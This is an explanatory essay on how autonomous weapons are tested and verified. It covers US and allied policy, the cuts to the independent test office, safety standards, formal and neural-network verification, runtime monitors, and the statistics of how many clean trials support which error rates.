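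For developmental testing, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends continuous and adversarial testing, among other methods. It presents these as emerging best practices, and they don't set a pass mark.

### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) orders a revision of the directive. The revision must follow the memorandum's general policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI.

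That policy still calls for "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until about 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. But the sentence on testing lists aims such as integrity, availability and interoperability and does not mention unintended engagements, so a weapon could do well on every listed aim and still attack the wrong vehicle.

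No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the September deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the testing rules have changed. Anyone who cites the January 2023 version should give its date and note that it may have been replaced.

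To justify speed, the administration argues that earlier governments imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rivals fielded autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It adds that AI can make operations more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also cites "surging demand" for AI among the forces. Hegseth supports the case by comparing cheap drones to the longbows English archers used at Agincourt to beat a larger French army in expensive armour.

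One argument for fielding weapons faster is that enemies change their jammers and decoys quickly, so a weapon that spends two years in testing may be ready for equipment that the enemy has already replaced. Delay can also lead to more civilian deaths, because troops waiting for an accurate weapon will fight with whatever they have, which may be less accurate.

The critics worry about what the Pentagon will cut to save time. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Gallego's office (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians in countries that host American forces. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to make the host country close its bases or airspace to the United States. Hegseth had until 26 June to answer the letter's six questions, one of which was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on these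 weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm during development and testing.

Gallego's point about deliberate deception seems especially strong, because ordinary trials with passing civilian traffic don't show how a weapon responds to someone trying to make it attack the wrong thing. Enemies also adapt quickly, and a new decoy makes last year's results less reliable. That is a good reason to test faster and more often, but not to let commanders launch with less evidence.

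Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. If commanders must answer for a weapon's mistakes, they have a strong case for seeing the evidence on how often it makes them.

### Who checks the testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 partly because people who have spent years on a weapon usually want it to pass. The armed services run most operational tests, while the office approves the test plans for major programmes and others under its oversight, evaluates the results and reports to both Congress and the secretary. It also wrote the 2024 manual. Under the directive, other officials approve autonomous weapons, and the office only has a representative on the working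 group that advises them.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He argued that the office was doing redundant work that the law did not require, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

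The services can still test weapons after these cuts, but fewer people are left to notice that a plan has no night trials, or that all 300 civilian vehicles were white vans. Software that learns from data needs more of this scrutiny than older weapons did, because reviewers have to examine the data as well as the weapon. Some of the office's work may well have been redundant, but it is hard to believe half the staff could do the extra work properly.

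In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence authorisation act for 2027 that would write the directive's review process into law and set criteria for testing. It would also give the test office the job of ensuring that weapons work "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the department would log failures and near misses. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

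Putting the reviews into law would stop a defence secretary from abolishing them by reissuing a directive. It would not by itself make them more exact, because the duty proposed for the test office repeats the directive's wording. The log could be more valuable, because it would let testers compare their predictions with what happened in use.

The House Armed Services Committee's version defers more to the Pentagon, according to Liang. Its section "Update of Policy on Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems" would tell the department to update its own policy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, a House amendment would extend that policy to software that recommends targets or helps to plan attacks.

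Several other bills focus on human responsibility. Senator Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026) would set requirements for human judgment in the use of force, and the Senate committee adopted large parts of its text. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, published by GovInfo, defines a "designated commander" for each weapon as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over it. The *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), from Representative Beyer's office, would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising an attack. Identifying who is responsible is useful, but it does not help a commander predict how the weapon will respond to objects such as buses.

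None of these proposals was law in early December. The Senate voted 50 to 46 on 14 July and failed to open debate on its defence bill, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Such motions normally need 60 votes. The Washington Sun reported that on 3 December Congress was still deciding what to put in the annual bill, so the provisions on autonomous weapons may yet change or disappear.

One provision of the Senate bill could weaken independent testing. It provides for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command under a four-star officer. Liang describes the command as mandatory, while the Senate Armed Services Committee describes the bill as "permitting" it. If the Pentagon creates the command, that officer would also take the lead in operational testing of drones and other autonomous machines, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary by the bill-tracking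 site PRIA. The commander could also buy limited test and prototype equipment, in contracts of up to $20 million each.

Supporters say the command would bring scattered drone programmes together. A Senate staff member told reporters that it would "help integrate and go fast", according to DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026). The people who will use drones are also well placed to notice when a test is unrealistic. But the same officer would have to get drones to the troops quickly and judge whether they are ready. Even an honest officer may find it hard to fail a drone that the command has promised to deliver. If Congress wants the command to test drones quickly itself, it could at least leave the final evaluation to the independent office and give that office enough people to do it.

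Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September without waiting for the bill, and a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as its start date, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command looks like the bill's idea under another name, though it isn't certain that the two plans will merge. The project's leaders intend to discuss buying powers and "service-like authorities" with Congress by the end of December. If Congress doesn't act, they wrote, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. It is unclear whether those would include authority over testing.

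### Britain, Australia and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. Teams must assess the risks of each project, and more serious risks require more senior approval, up to ministers. In the United States, the weapon's class determines whether it needs senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon that often confuses lorries with missile launchers avoids senior review there, but in Britain its risk rating could mean that a minister must approve it. A weakness of the British system is that it relies heavily on an honest rating by a team that wants its project to go ahead. JSP 936 calls for verification and validation throughout a system's life but, like the American directive, sets no general error rate.

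Australia told the UN expert group in 2019 that its approach was a "system of control". The controls begin with law and design, continue through testing, legal review and training, and end with the rules for a particular operation and a review afterwards. On this view, people exercise much of their control over a weapon long before anyone launches it. This is a sensible account of how armed forces work, but it relies heavily on testing, and Australia did not specify how good the test results must be.

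NATO has principles rather than a procedure for approving weapons. Its 2021 principle on reliability closely follows one the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Both require AI to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested for those uses throughout its life. Certification can use NATO's procedures or a member's own, so two allies can meet the principle but require very different amounts of evidence. If one lends the searching munition to the other, the borrowing commander needs the test results, because he or she would not know from a pass alone what the lender's tests required.

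## Checking hardware and software against a specification

The result of verification depends heavily on what the specification contains, so the work starts with writing requirements that an engineer can check.

A buyer's requirement that the searching munition stay inside its search area is too vague to check. A testable version might require the software to block the firing signal within a tenth of a second whenever the munition's computed position is outside the boundary loaded before launch. Because this version specifies a condition, a required result and a time limit, an engineer can try to make the software violate it. It also exposes the assumption that the computed position is right.

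Requirements for behaviour are harder to write. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems gives the example of a robot arm that has to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. A team may require the arm to grasp the tool but touch no objects, which is contradictory because the tool is an object. The team may instead list the objects to avoid, but the list will omit any that turn up later. Or it may delete the behaviour from the requirements as untestable. "Do not attack civilian vehicles" has the same problem, because any list of civilian vehicles will be incomplete.

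### Hazards and hardware

Engineers also work backwards from the accidents they want to prevent. American programmes follow MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. Under its 2012 edition, engineers list the hazards and rate each one by how bad the outcome would be, from negligible to catastrophic, and by how likely it is, from frequent to improbable. A death counts as catastrophic. The two ratings determine the level of risk, and a higher risk needs a more senior official to accept it. Engineers should design the hazard out if they can, and rely on warnings and training only as a last resort.

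Software fits badly into this scheme. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that software does not wear out and that its defects do not follow the usual statistics of failure. Under MIL-STD-882, engineers therefore assess how much control the software has. Software that could kill someone before anyone has time to intervene, as the munition's targeting software could, would belong in the top class, which calls for analysis of its requirements, design and code, and for in-depth safety testing. The class determines how thoroughly engineers must examine the software, but it provides no estimate of how often the software will pick the wrong vehicle.

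Accidents can also happen when every part works, as when the munition dives on a harvester. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits this kind of accident. Analysts map what controls what, then consider what would happen if each command were missing, came when it shouldn't, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or ended too soon. For the munition, they would ask what happens if an abort command arrives after the final dive has begun.

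The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft was about to fly and had already been through the compulsory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. For instance, some procedures for handing control between the person and the software were ambiguous. However, the quality of STPA's results depends on who does the analysis, and the method does not produce probabilities.

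Hardware tests are more familiar. Engineers test the motor, battery, seeker and fuze separately and then together. Under MIL-STD-810, the American standard for environmental tests, they expose equipment to heat, cold, vibration, shock, salt fog and blowing sand, and check that it still works. A seeker may still produce a picture after an hour of vibration, but if the picture is slightly blurred, engineers also need to find out whether the software can still recognise vehicles in it.

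The American safety standard for fuzes allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a fuze will arm or fire before the arming sequence begins. A fuze must have at least two independent safety features, which might respond to different physical events, such as the jolt of launch and the rush of air in flight. If each feature fails once in a thousand times, and the failures really are independent, both fail together once in a million, which is how a design can be shown to meet the limit without testing millions of fuzes.

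The same arithmetic doesn't work well for recognising targets. Engineers could install two neural networks and let the munition attack only if both classify the object as a tank. But if both were trained on similar pictures and one misclassifies a bulldozer as a tank, the other probably will too, so multiplying their error rates would make the munition look much safer than it is.

### Code that people wrote

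Much of the munition's software is ordinary code for tasks such as navigation, timing, radio communication and arming the warhead. Other engineers read it to look for mistakes. *Static analysis* programs then examine the code without running it, and find faults such as variables used before they have a value or instructions that can never run.

*Formal methods* use mathematics to prove that software has a stated property in every case, including cases nobody thought to test. In *model checking*, engineers build a simplified model of the software, and a tool explores every state the model can reach. For example, an abort command might arrive a thousandth of a second before or after the software arms the warhead. Testers on a range could miss the one dangerous order of events for years, but a model checker checks every order. In *deductive proof*, people or programs derive the property step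 by step from the rules of the programming language, often with a proof assistant that checks each step.

These methods work on real programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the 15th competition between tools that check C and Java code automatically. Bigger proofs have taken much more labour. In 2009 an Australian team finished a machine-checked proof of seL4, an operating system core with fewer than 10,000 lines of C, after about 20 person-years of work.

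The Department of Defense's AI guidebook accepts that formal methods, where they apply, give more confidence than testing. But these methods cover only the property that someone wrote down. Proof that the munition's software blocks the firing signal outside the loaded boundary won't help if the crew loaded the wrong boundary.

### What can be proved about a neural network

If a neural network picks the target, reviewers have no written rules to check, because programmers don't write rules for the network's choices. The network is a long calculation whose numbers, called parameters, come from training on examples. Reviewers can see how the program multiplies these numbers, but that doesn't show them how it tells a tank from a bulldozer.

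As *DeepSafe* (2017) notes, engineers train and test a network on a finite set of examples and then expect it to do well on others. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. The property that researchers prove most often is *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an image x, for a distance ε, if no image within ε of x gets a different classification:

for every image x′ in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in x by at most ε, class(x′) = class(x).

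A toy example shows how such a proof works. An image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with brightness 0.6 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tiny network calculates:

- a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- score = a − 2b − 0.1

It classifies the object as a lorry if the score is above zero and as a tank otherwise. Here a is 0.4 and b is 0, so the score is 0.3 and it classifies the object as a lorry.

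If ε is 0.1, the first pixel can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. Their difference is at least 0.2 and their sum is at most 1, so a is at least 0.2 and b is zero. The score is therefore at least 0.1, which proves, without testing any images, that the classifier labels every image in this range a lorry. If ε is 0.2, both pixels can be 0.4. Then a and b are both zero, the score is −0.1 and the classifier labels the image a tank. The property is therefore false, and a verification tool can show engineers this image, which is called a counterexample.

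At an ε of 0.14 the property is true but harder to prove. The lowest possible a, 0.12, and the highest possible b, 0.08, would together give a score of −0.14. No single image produces both, so this rough calculation can't show whether the property holds. The tool has to check two cases separately. If the pixels add up to 1 or less, b is zero and the score is at least 0.02. If they add up to more than 1, the first pixel must be above 0.66, which makes a more than 0.32 and the score more than 0.06. The score is positive in both cases, so the property holds.

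This splitting into cases makes large networks hard to verify. Each artificial neuron of the common form max(0, …) can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰. Good tools check only a small fraction of these.

### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its prototype uses 45 small neural networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft, such as the distance between them, and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as a sharp left turn or "clear of conflict". For example, engineers would want the network not to advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing.

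In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Their tool dealt with the simple linear parts of the calculation first and split the problem into separate cases only when it had to. Even so, some checks took days and others never finished.

Nine years later, the same checks are routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 checks on ACAS Xu, software meant to prevent collisions. Three tools settled every check. The property held in 139 cases and was false in 47.

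The field has also grown quickly. In February 2025, the Department of Defense's AI guidebook still used a network of 10,000 neurons, verified in 2018, to show what was feasible. That year's verification competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems, and its largest network had 138 million parameters. The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on five of those sets, according to Ladner and colleagues.

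| Networks | Parameters | Checks settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers (small photos) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45 |
| TinyImageNet classifier (small photos) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 (large photos) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. The tool settled every check for the largest network, but some of those checks allowed only one pixel to change. It failed on more than a third of the checks for vision transformers, a newer design with more complicated arithmetic, even though those networks were tiny. All 36 results for the 45 traffic-sign properties were counterexamples, and no tool proved any of the properties.

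Networks trained to be provably robust tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list one that classifies 84 per cent of small photos correctly. For 66 per cent of the photos, its answer provably stays correct when brightness changes by up to two steps on the usual 255-step scale. A similar network classifies 57 per cent correctly, and for 35 per cent its answer provably stays correct under changes of up to eight steps. A seeker that misidentified four vehicles in ten would not be acceptable even with a proof of robustness.

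The tools also make mistakes. The organisers marked answers from eight of the 13 tools as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, including one from the winner. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an image very close to the line between two classes may change class when the same network runs on a different processor. The organisers dealt with this by fixing the software version and the type of computer. Engineers verifying a network for a munition would similarly have to account for the munition's processor.

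### Conditions nobody can write

Faster tools will probably solve some of these problems, but engineers would still face the more serious problem of writing the properties to check. They could write useful properties for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities such as distance, direction and speed, which pilots themselves use to describe a possible collision. The inputs to a munition's seeker may be thousands of pixels, and no one knows how to write "civilian" or "surrendering soldier" as a condition on pixels. Soldiers may surrender by raising their hands, showing a white cloth or dropping a rifle, and whether they are surrendering may depend on what happened ten seconds earlier. If engineers could write the condition exactly, they could program it directly and would not need to train a network to recognise it.

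Local robustness avoids this problem by starting with a picture that a person has labelled, say as "bus", and the proof extends that label to nearly identical pictures. It does not cover the same bus from another angle, in the rain or with a mattress on its roof, because these change many pixels by far more than a few steps. It does cover small deliberate changes to the image, but an enemy can make larger ones, for example by throwing a net over a lorry.

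Researchers have tried to make the problems more realistic. One set in the 2026 competition involves real camera movements, but the examples Ladner and colleagues give are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A munition in flight moves much further than that from one picture to the next.

A more promising idea is to use a second network in place of the missing definition. In another set of checks, a generator network draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance. The tool then checks whether the network being tested estimates that distance correctly for every picture the generator can draw within a small range of settings. The best two tools settled 20 of the 21 checks, 12 of them by finding a counterexample. Someone could train a generator of buses in the same way and try to prove that a seeker never mistakes its pictures for tanks.

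Such a proof would be far more useful than one about a single photograph, but it would hold only for buses as the generator draws them. A generator that learned from city buses might never draw a burnt-out minibus with people sheltering behind it. Engineers would have to validate the generator by comparing its pictures with real buses.

### A simple monitor around a complex component

Engineers can get firm guarantees from a weapon whose network they can't verify by restricting what the network can do. In *runtime assurance*, the complex component chooses actions, and a small, separate program called a monitor checks them against fixed limits. If an action would break a limit, the monitor blocks it and switches to a simpler alternative. The monitor can be short and its limits can be plain numbers, so engineers can verify it thoroughly with the methods they use for ordinary code.

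The US Air Force does something similar with the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test experimental flight software. In 2023, AI software flew it in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A, and its safety system could disconnect the software and return control to them if the aircraft exceeded preset limits. Engineers could therefore test software at fighter speeds without first proving how it would behave. The limits concerned safe flight, so the safety system did not need to assess whether the software's tactics were good.

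A munition has no pilot to take over, so its fallback might be to fly to an empty spot and disarm itself. Its monitor would check that the munition is inside its area, that its time has not run out and that nobody has sent an abort command. The limits need margins. If the munition flies at 50 metres per second, the monitor checks its position ten times a second and turning away takes two seconds, the munition could travel 105 metres between crossing a line and turning back. If its computed position can also be wrong by 15 metres, the monitor has to react at least 120 metres inside the real boundary.

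The monitor needs testing too. According to the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, testers must check that the monitor recognises in time when the main component is not dependable, that the system switches to the fallback correctly, that the fallback works, and that the parts don't interact in harmful ways. The department's autonomy guidebook adds that defining the limits can be a significant challenge. The guarantees also depend on the sensors and the radio. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, the error may grow well beyond 15 metres, and an abort command has no effect if the munition doesn't receive it. A cautious designer would have the munition disarm itself whenever it can't determine its position reliably.

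A good monitor dependably enforces the commander's chosen limits on area and time, so the commander can have a well-founded expectation of where the munition may strike and how long it stays dangerous. This matters a lot to people in a village two kilometres beyond the boundary, or to a convoy of refugees due three hours after the time limit.

The monitor helps much less with what the munition strikes inside the area. To block an attack on the wrong vehicle, it would have to recognise the mistake reliably, and a small verified program that could do this would make the network largely unnecessary. Crude checks can still help. For example, a ban on attacking anything shorter than five metres would protect most family cars, if the seeker can measure length reliably, but not buses or harvesters.

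The Department of Defense's AI guidebook suggests also checking whether an input is unlike anything in the network's training data. The munition could then hold its fire when the input is unfamiliar. This check seems well worth having, but it helps least with an object like a bulldozer that looks much like the tanks in the training images. Testers would have to measure how often the check catches such cases.

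### AI that speeds up verification

AI has begun to reduce the effort that verification takes. The runner-up in the 2026 competition was vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Ladner and colleagues, vibecheck scored 2,279 points in the main track against the winner's 2,344, and the organisers found no wrong answers in its results. An older tool from Bak's group, nnenum, came 11th.

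In this case AI wrote a tool that checks neural networks. The same skills could make proofs about ordinary software much cheaper. If a proof on the scale of seL4's took days instead of years, a weapons programme could re-prove its boundary, timer and abort code after every update. That would weaken the usual excuse for skipping such proofs, that they cost too much and take too long. It would also suit a government that wants to field weapons quickly.

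Engineers would not have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small, well-understood program can check each step. Verifiers for neural networks are harder to inspect when they report only that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require a checkable proof with each such answer.

Making proofs easier to produce would leave the specification problem mostly unsolved. AI could help draft specifications, and it might well detect that one omitted bulldozers. It could also produce better generators of example buses. But someone would still have to judge whether the formal property matches the legal definition of a civilian, and nobody has yet written a property that comes close. For the munition and the 40 civilian vehicles, testers still have to estimate the wrong-target rate from trials.

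## How many trials support how much confidence

A record of 300 trials without a wrong attack can make high rates of wrong attacks implausible, but it doesn't show that the munition never attacks civilian vehicles. A munition that attacks one in every thousand would probably have produced the same record.

If a munition's true wrong-target rate is p per trial and no trial affects any other, the probability that it completes n trials without attacking a wrong target is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, that probability is about 1 in 430 if p is 2 per cent, about 1 in 20 if p is 1 per cent, and 74 per cent if p is 0.1 per cent.

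Testers pick a confidence level C, such as 95 per cent, and reject every rate that would have produced a clean record with a probability below 1 − C. The highest rate they can't reject is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C, so p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n).

If a weapon makes no wrong-target errors in n trials, the upper limit on its error rate at 95 per cent confidence is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The munition's 300 error-free trials therefore support a wrong-target rate of at most 0.99 per cent. Testers would need 2,995 error-free trials to support a rate of at most 0.1 per cent.

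The table shows the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean record.

| Clean trials | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.1% | 12.7% | 18.9% |
| 300 | 0.23% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.15% |

The first row is typical of live firings, since each one uses up an expensive weapon. If troops fire a missile 22 times without a failure, they have shown at 95 per cent confidence only that it is at least about 87 per cent reliable. By September 2019 the American missile-defence system THAAD had hit its target in all 16 of its intercept tests since 2006. If we treat those tests as independent trials, they show at the same confidence only that THAAD is at least about 83 per cent reliable, though it may be much better.

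Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95 per cent confidence", in the classical sense, means that if the rate were above the limit, a clean record would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. This is easily misread as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the limit. Calculating that probability also requires an estimate of how likely the various rates were before the test.

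### Good weapons that fail the test

If the munition had attacked one of the 300 vehicles, the limit at 95 per cent confidence would have risen from 0.99 to about 1.6 per cent. Testers would then need 473 trials in total, with no further wrong attacks, to bring it down to 1 per cent.

A weapon also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. Suppose a programme wants to show that a munition attacks at most 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, and requires 299 clean trials, the minimum needed. A munition with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would pass only 22 per cent of the time. To pass 95 per cent of the time, a munition could attack only about one civilian vehicle in 5,800.

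Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. With autonomous weapons, the consumer's risk also falls on bystanders, such as people driving past. A programme can reduce both risks only by running more trials. If it can't run more, it has to decide which mistake it would rather make, and it should record that decision before anyone sees the results.

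### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

The amount of testing needed becomes impractical when the tolerable failure rate is very low. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would still wait 114 years on average.

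Fixing bugs during testing doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, used data from an earlier experiment in which programmers had removed six bugs from a program and brought its failure rate below one input in a thousand. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 bugs were fixed, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) reports the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures.

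They also worked out what a clean record is worth to someone who starts with no opinion about the software. After it has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours such an observer can give only even odds that the next 1,000 will be clean. By the same reasoning, after 300 clean encounters, the odds are about even that the next 300 will be clean too.

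Self-driving cars brought the argument to a wider public. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles without a death, enough to show at the same confidence level only that their fatality rate was no more than about 200 times that of human drivers.

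Measuring a rate takes more trials than showing that it is below some limit. According to Kalra and Paddock, estimating a rate to within 20 per cent requires about 96 failures. For the cars, that means 8.8 billion miles. For a munition with a wrong-target rate of 1 per cent, it would take about 9,600 encounters to see that many failures, and at a rate of 0.1 per cent it would take 96,000.

### Why the argument is weaker for weapons

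These arguments are correct, but they concern standards far stricter than anything the munition's 300 trials could support. Showing a wrong-target rate of one in a thousand takes thousands of encounters, not billions. This would require a lot of flying, but an aircraft can carry the seeker past many vehicles without using up a munition. Cost is probably a smaller obstacle than finding enough different vehicles.

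In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that even sympathetic readers thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They had meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, Ashmore (2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

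Even Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for software that makes few decisions and that testers can run much faster than in real life. For example, software that receives one input a month could meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Testers can also run a munition's target-selection software on millions of recorded or simulated scenes, but somebody has to determine whether each answer was right. Littlewood and Strigini warn that when trials are quick and easy to run, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the marking are trustworthy. A million trials also help little if the scenes don't resemble the place where troops will use the weapon.

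The argument that testing is infeasible rules out extreme claims about the munition, such as a rate of one in a hundred million, but it doesn't justify failing to test a modest claim.

### Designed experiments

The Department of Defense estimates in its autonomy guidebook that weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy action can combine in billions or trillions of ways. Testers can only sample these combinations, and changing one condition at a time is inefficient. In a *designed experiment*, they change several conditions at once in a planned pattern.

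Eight conditions with two settings each, such as day or night, wet or dry, and moving or parked, make 256 combinations. A standard design uses only 16 of these, chosen so that each setting of every condition appears in eight runs. All 16 runs therefore help to show both the effect of darkness and the effect of rain.

Testing with fewer runs relies on the assumption that combinations of three or more conditions have no special effect. Even then, 16 runs can't fully separate the effects of different pairs of conditions. The assumption is reasonable for a rocket motor but less so for a neural network, which might recognise a bulldozer at dusk, on wet ground or from the side, yet fail to recognise it when all three apply.

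Sixteen runs also reveal very little about rare events. If the munition attacks 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, most sets of 16 runs will contain no wrong attack, however the experiment is designed. Designed experiments work much better with a measurement, such as the software's score for how closely each vehicle resembles a tank. A bus that scores just under the threshold for attack is a warning, which testers would miss if they recorded only that the munition did not attack. To estimate a wrong-target rate from these scores, however, testers have to make an assumption about how often scores exceed the highest one they saw.

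A good design also spreads trials evenly across conditions that occur unevenly in real operations. Suppose testers run half of their 300 trials by day, with no wrong attacks, and half at dusk, with six. The overall rate is 2 per cent, but only for the test's mix of conditions. If a tenth of real encounters happen at dusk, the expected rate is 0.4 per cent, and if four-fifths do, it is 3.2 per cent. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this kind of reweighting for existing test cases that don't match the expected mix. The method assumes that someone knows the mix, which an enemy may have reason to change.

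Reweighting can't make up for having few trials in a particular condition. If only 30 of the munition's 300 clean trials took place at dusk, they support only the claim that the failure rate at dusk is no more than 9.5 per cent. A commander who plans to attack at dusk should give that limit much more weight than the 0.99 per cent for the whole series, unless there is good reason to think the light makes no difference.

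### Stopping early

In a *sequential test*, testers look at the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the basic method during the Second World War. Testers choose an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, then keep a running score of which fits the results better.

Testers might treat a wrong-attack rate of 0.1 per cent as good for the munition and 1 per cent as bad, and accept a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction. A clean trial is slightly more likely under the good rate, by a factor of 0.999/0.99, while a wrong attack is ten times more likely under the bad rate. Under Wald's rule, testers can accept the munition after 326 clean trials. One wrong attack adds about 254 trials to that, and two in the first 180 or so trials are enough to reject the munition.

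A fixed-length test with the same risks would take 628 trials and allow two wrong attacks. If the munition's true rate of wrong attacks is 0.1 per cent, the sequential test ends after 326 trials about 72 per cent of the time. The sequential test assumes nothing about earlier evidence, but the trials must be independent, the munition must not change during the test, and the testers must follow the stopping rule.

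Breaking the last condition can make a bad weapon look good. Suppose the true rate of wrong attacks is 0.5 per cent, and engineers abandon each series when a wrong attack occurs, make a repair that changes nothing, and start again. They can expect 300 clean trials in a row at about the fifth attempt. If the report describes only the last series, it will look the same as a report on a munition that completed 300 clean trials at the first attempt. Anyone who relies on 300 clean trials should therefore ask how many other trials came before them.

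### Using earlier evidence

*Bayesian* methods start with a probability for each possible failure rate, based on what is known before the test, and update those probabilities with the results. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends them, and the department's 2024 manual tells testers to make full use of all relevant data, including contractor trials and simulations. Bayesian methods are attractive for weapons that are too expensive to fire hundreds of times.

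Choosing the starting probabilities is difficult because a clean record contains so little information that they can dominate the answer. In Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor states only how confident he or she is that the system meets some ambitious target. The method then searches every set of starting probabilities consistent with that statement and uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

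Their method is easy to apply to the munition. Say the engineers aimed for a wrong-target rate of 0.01 per cent, the claim to be supported is 0.1 per cent, and θ is the prior confidence that they hit their target. The worst case is that the rate is exactly 0.01 per cent with probability θ, and otherwise only just above 0.1 per cent. After n clean trials, the probability that the claim is true is at least

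θ(0.9999)ⁿ / [θ(0.9999)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(0.999)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95 per cent gives the number of clean trials needed.

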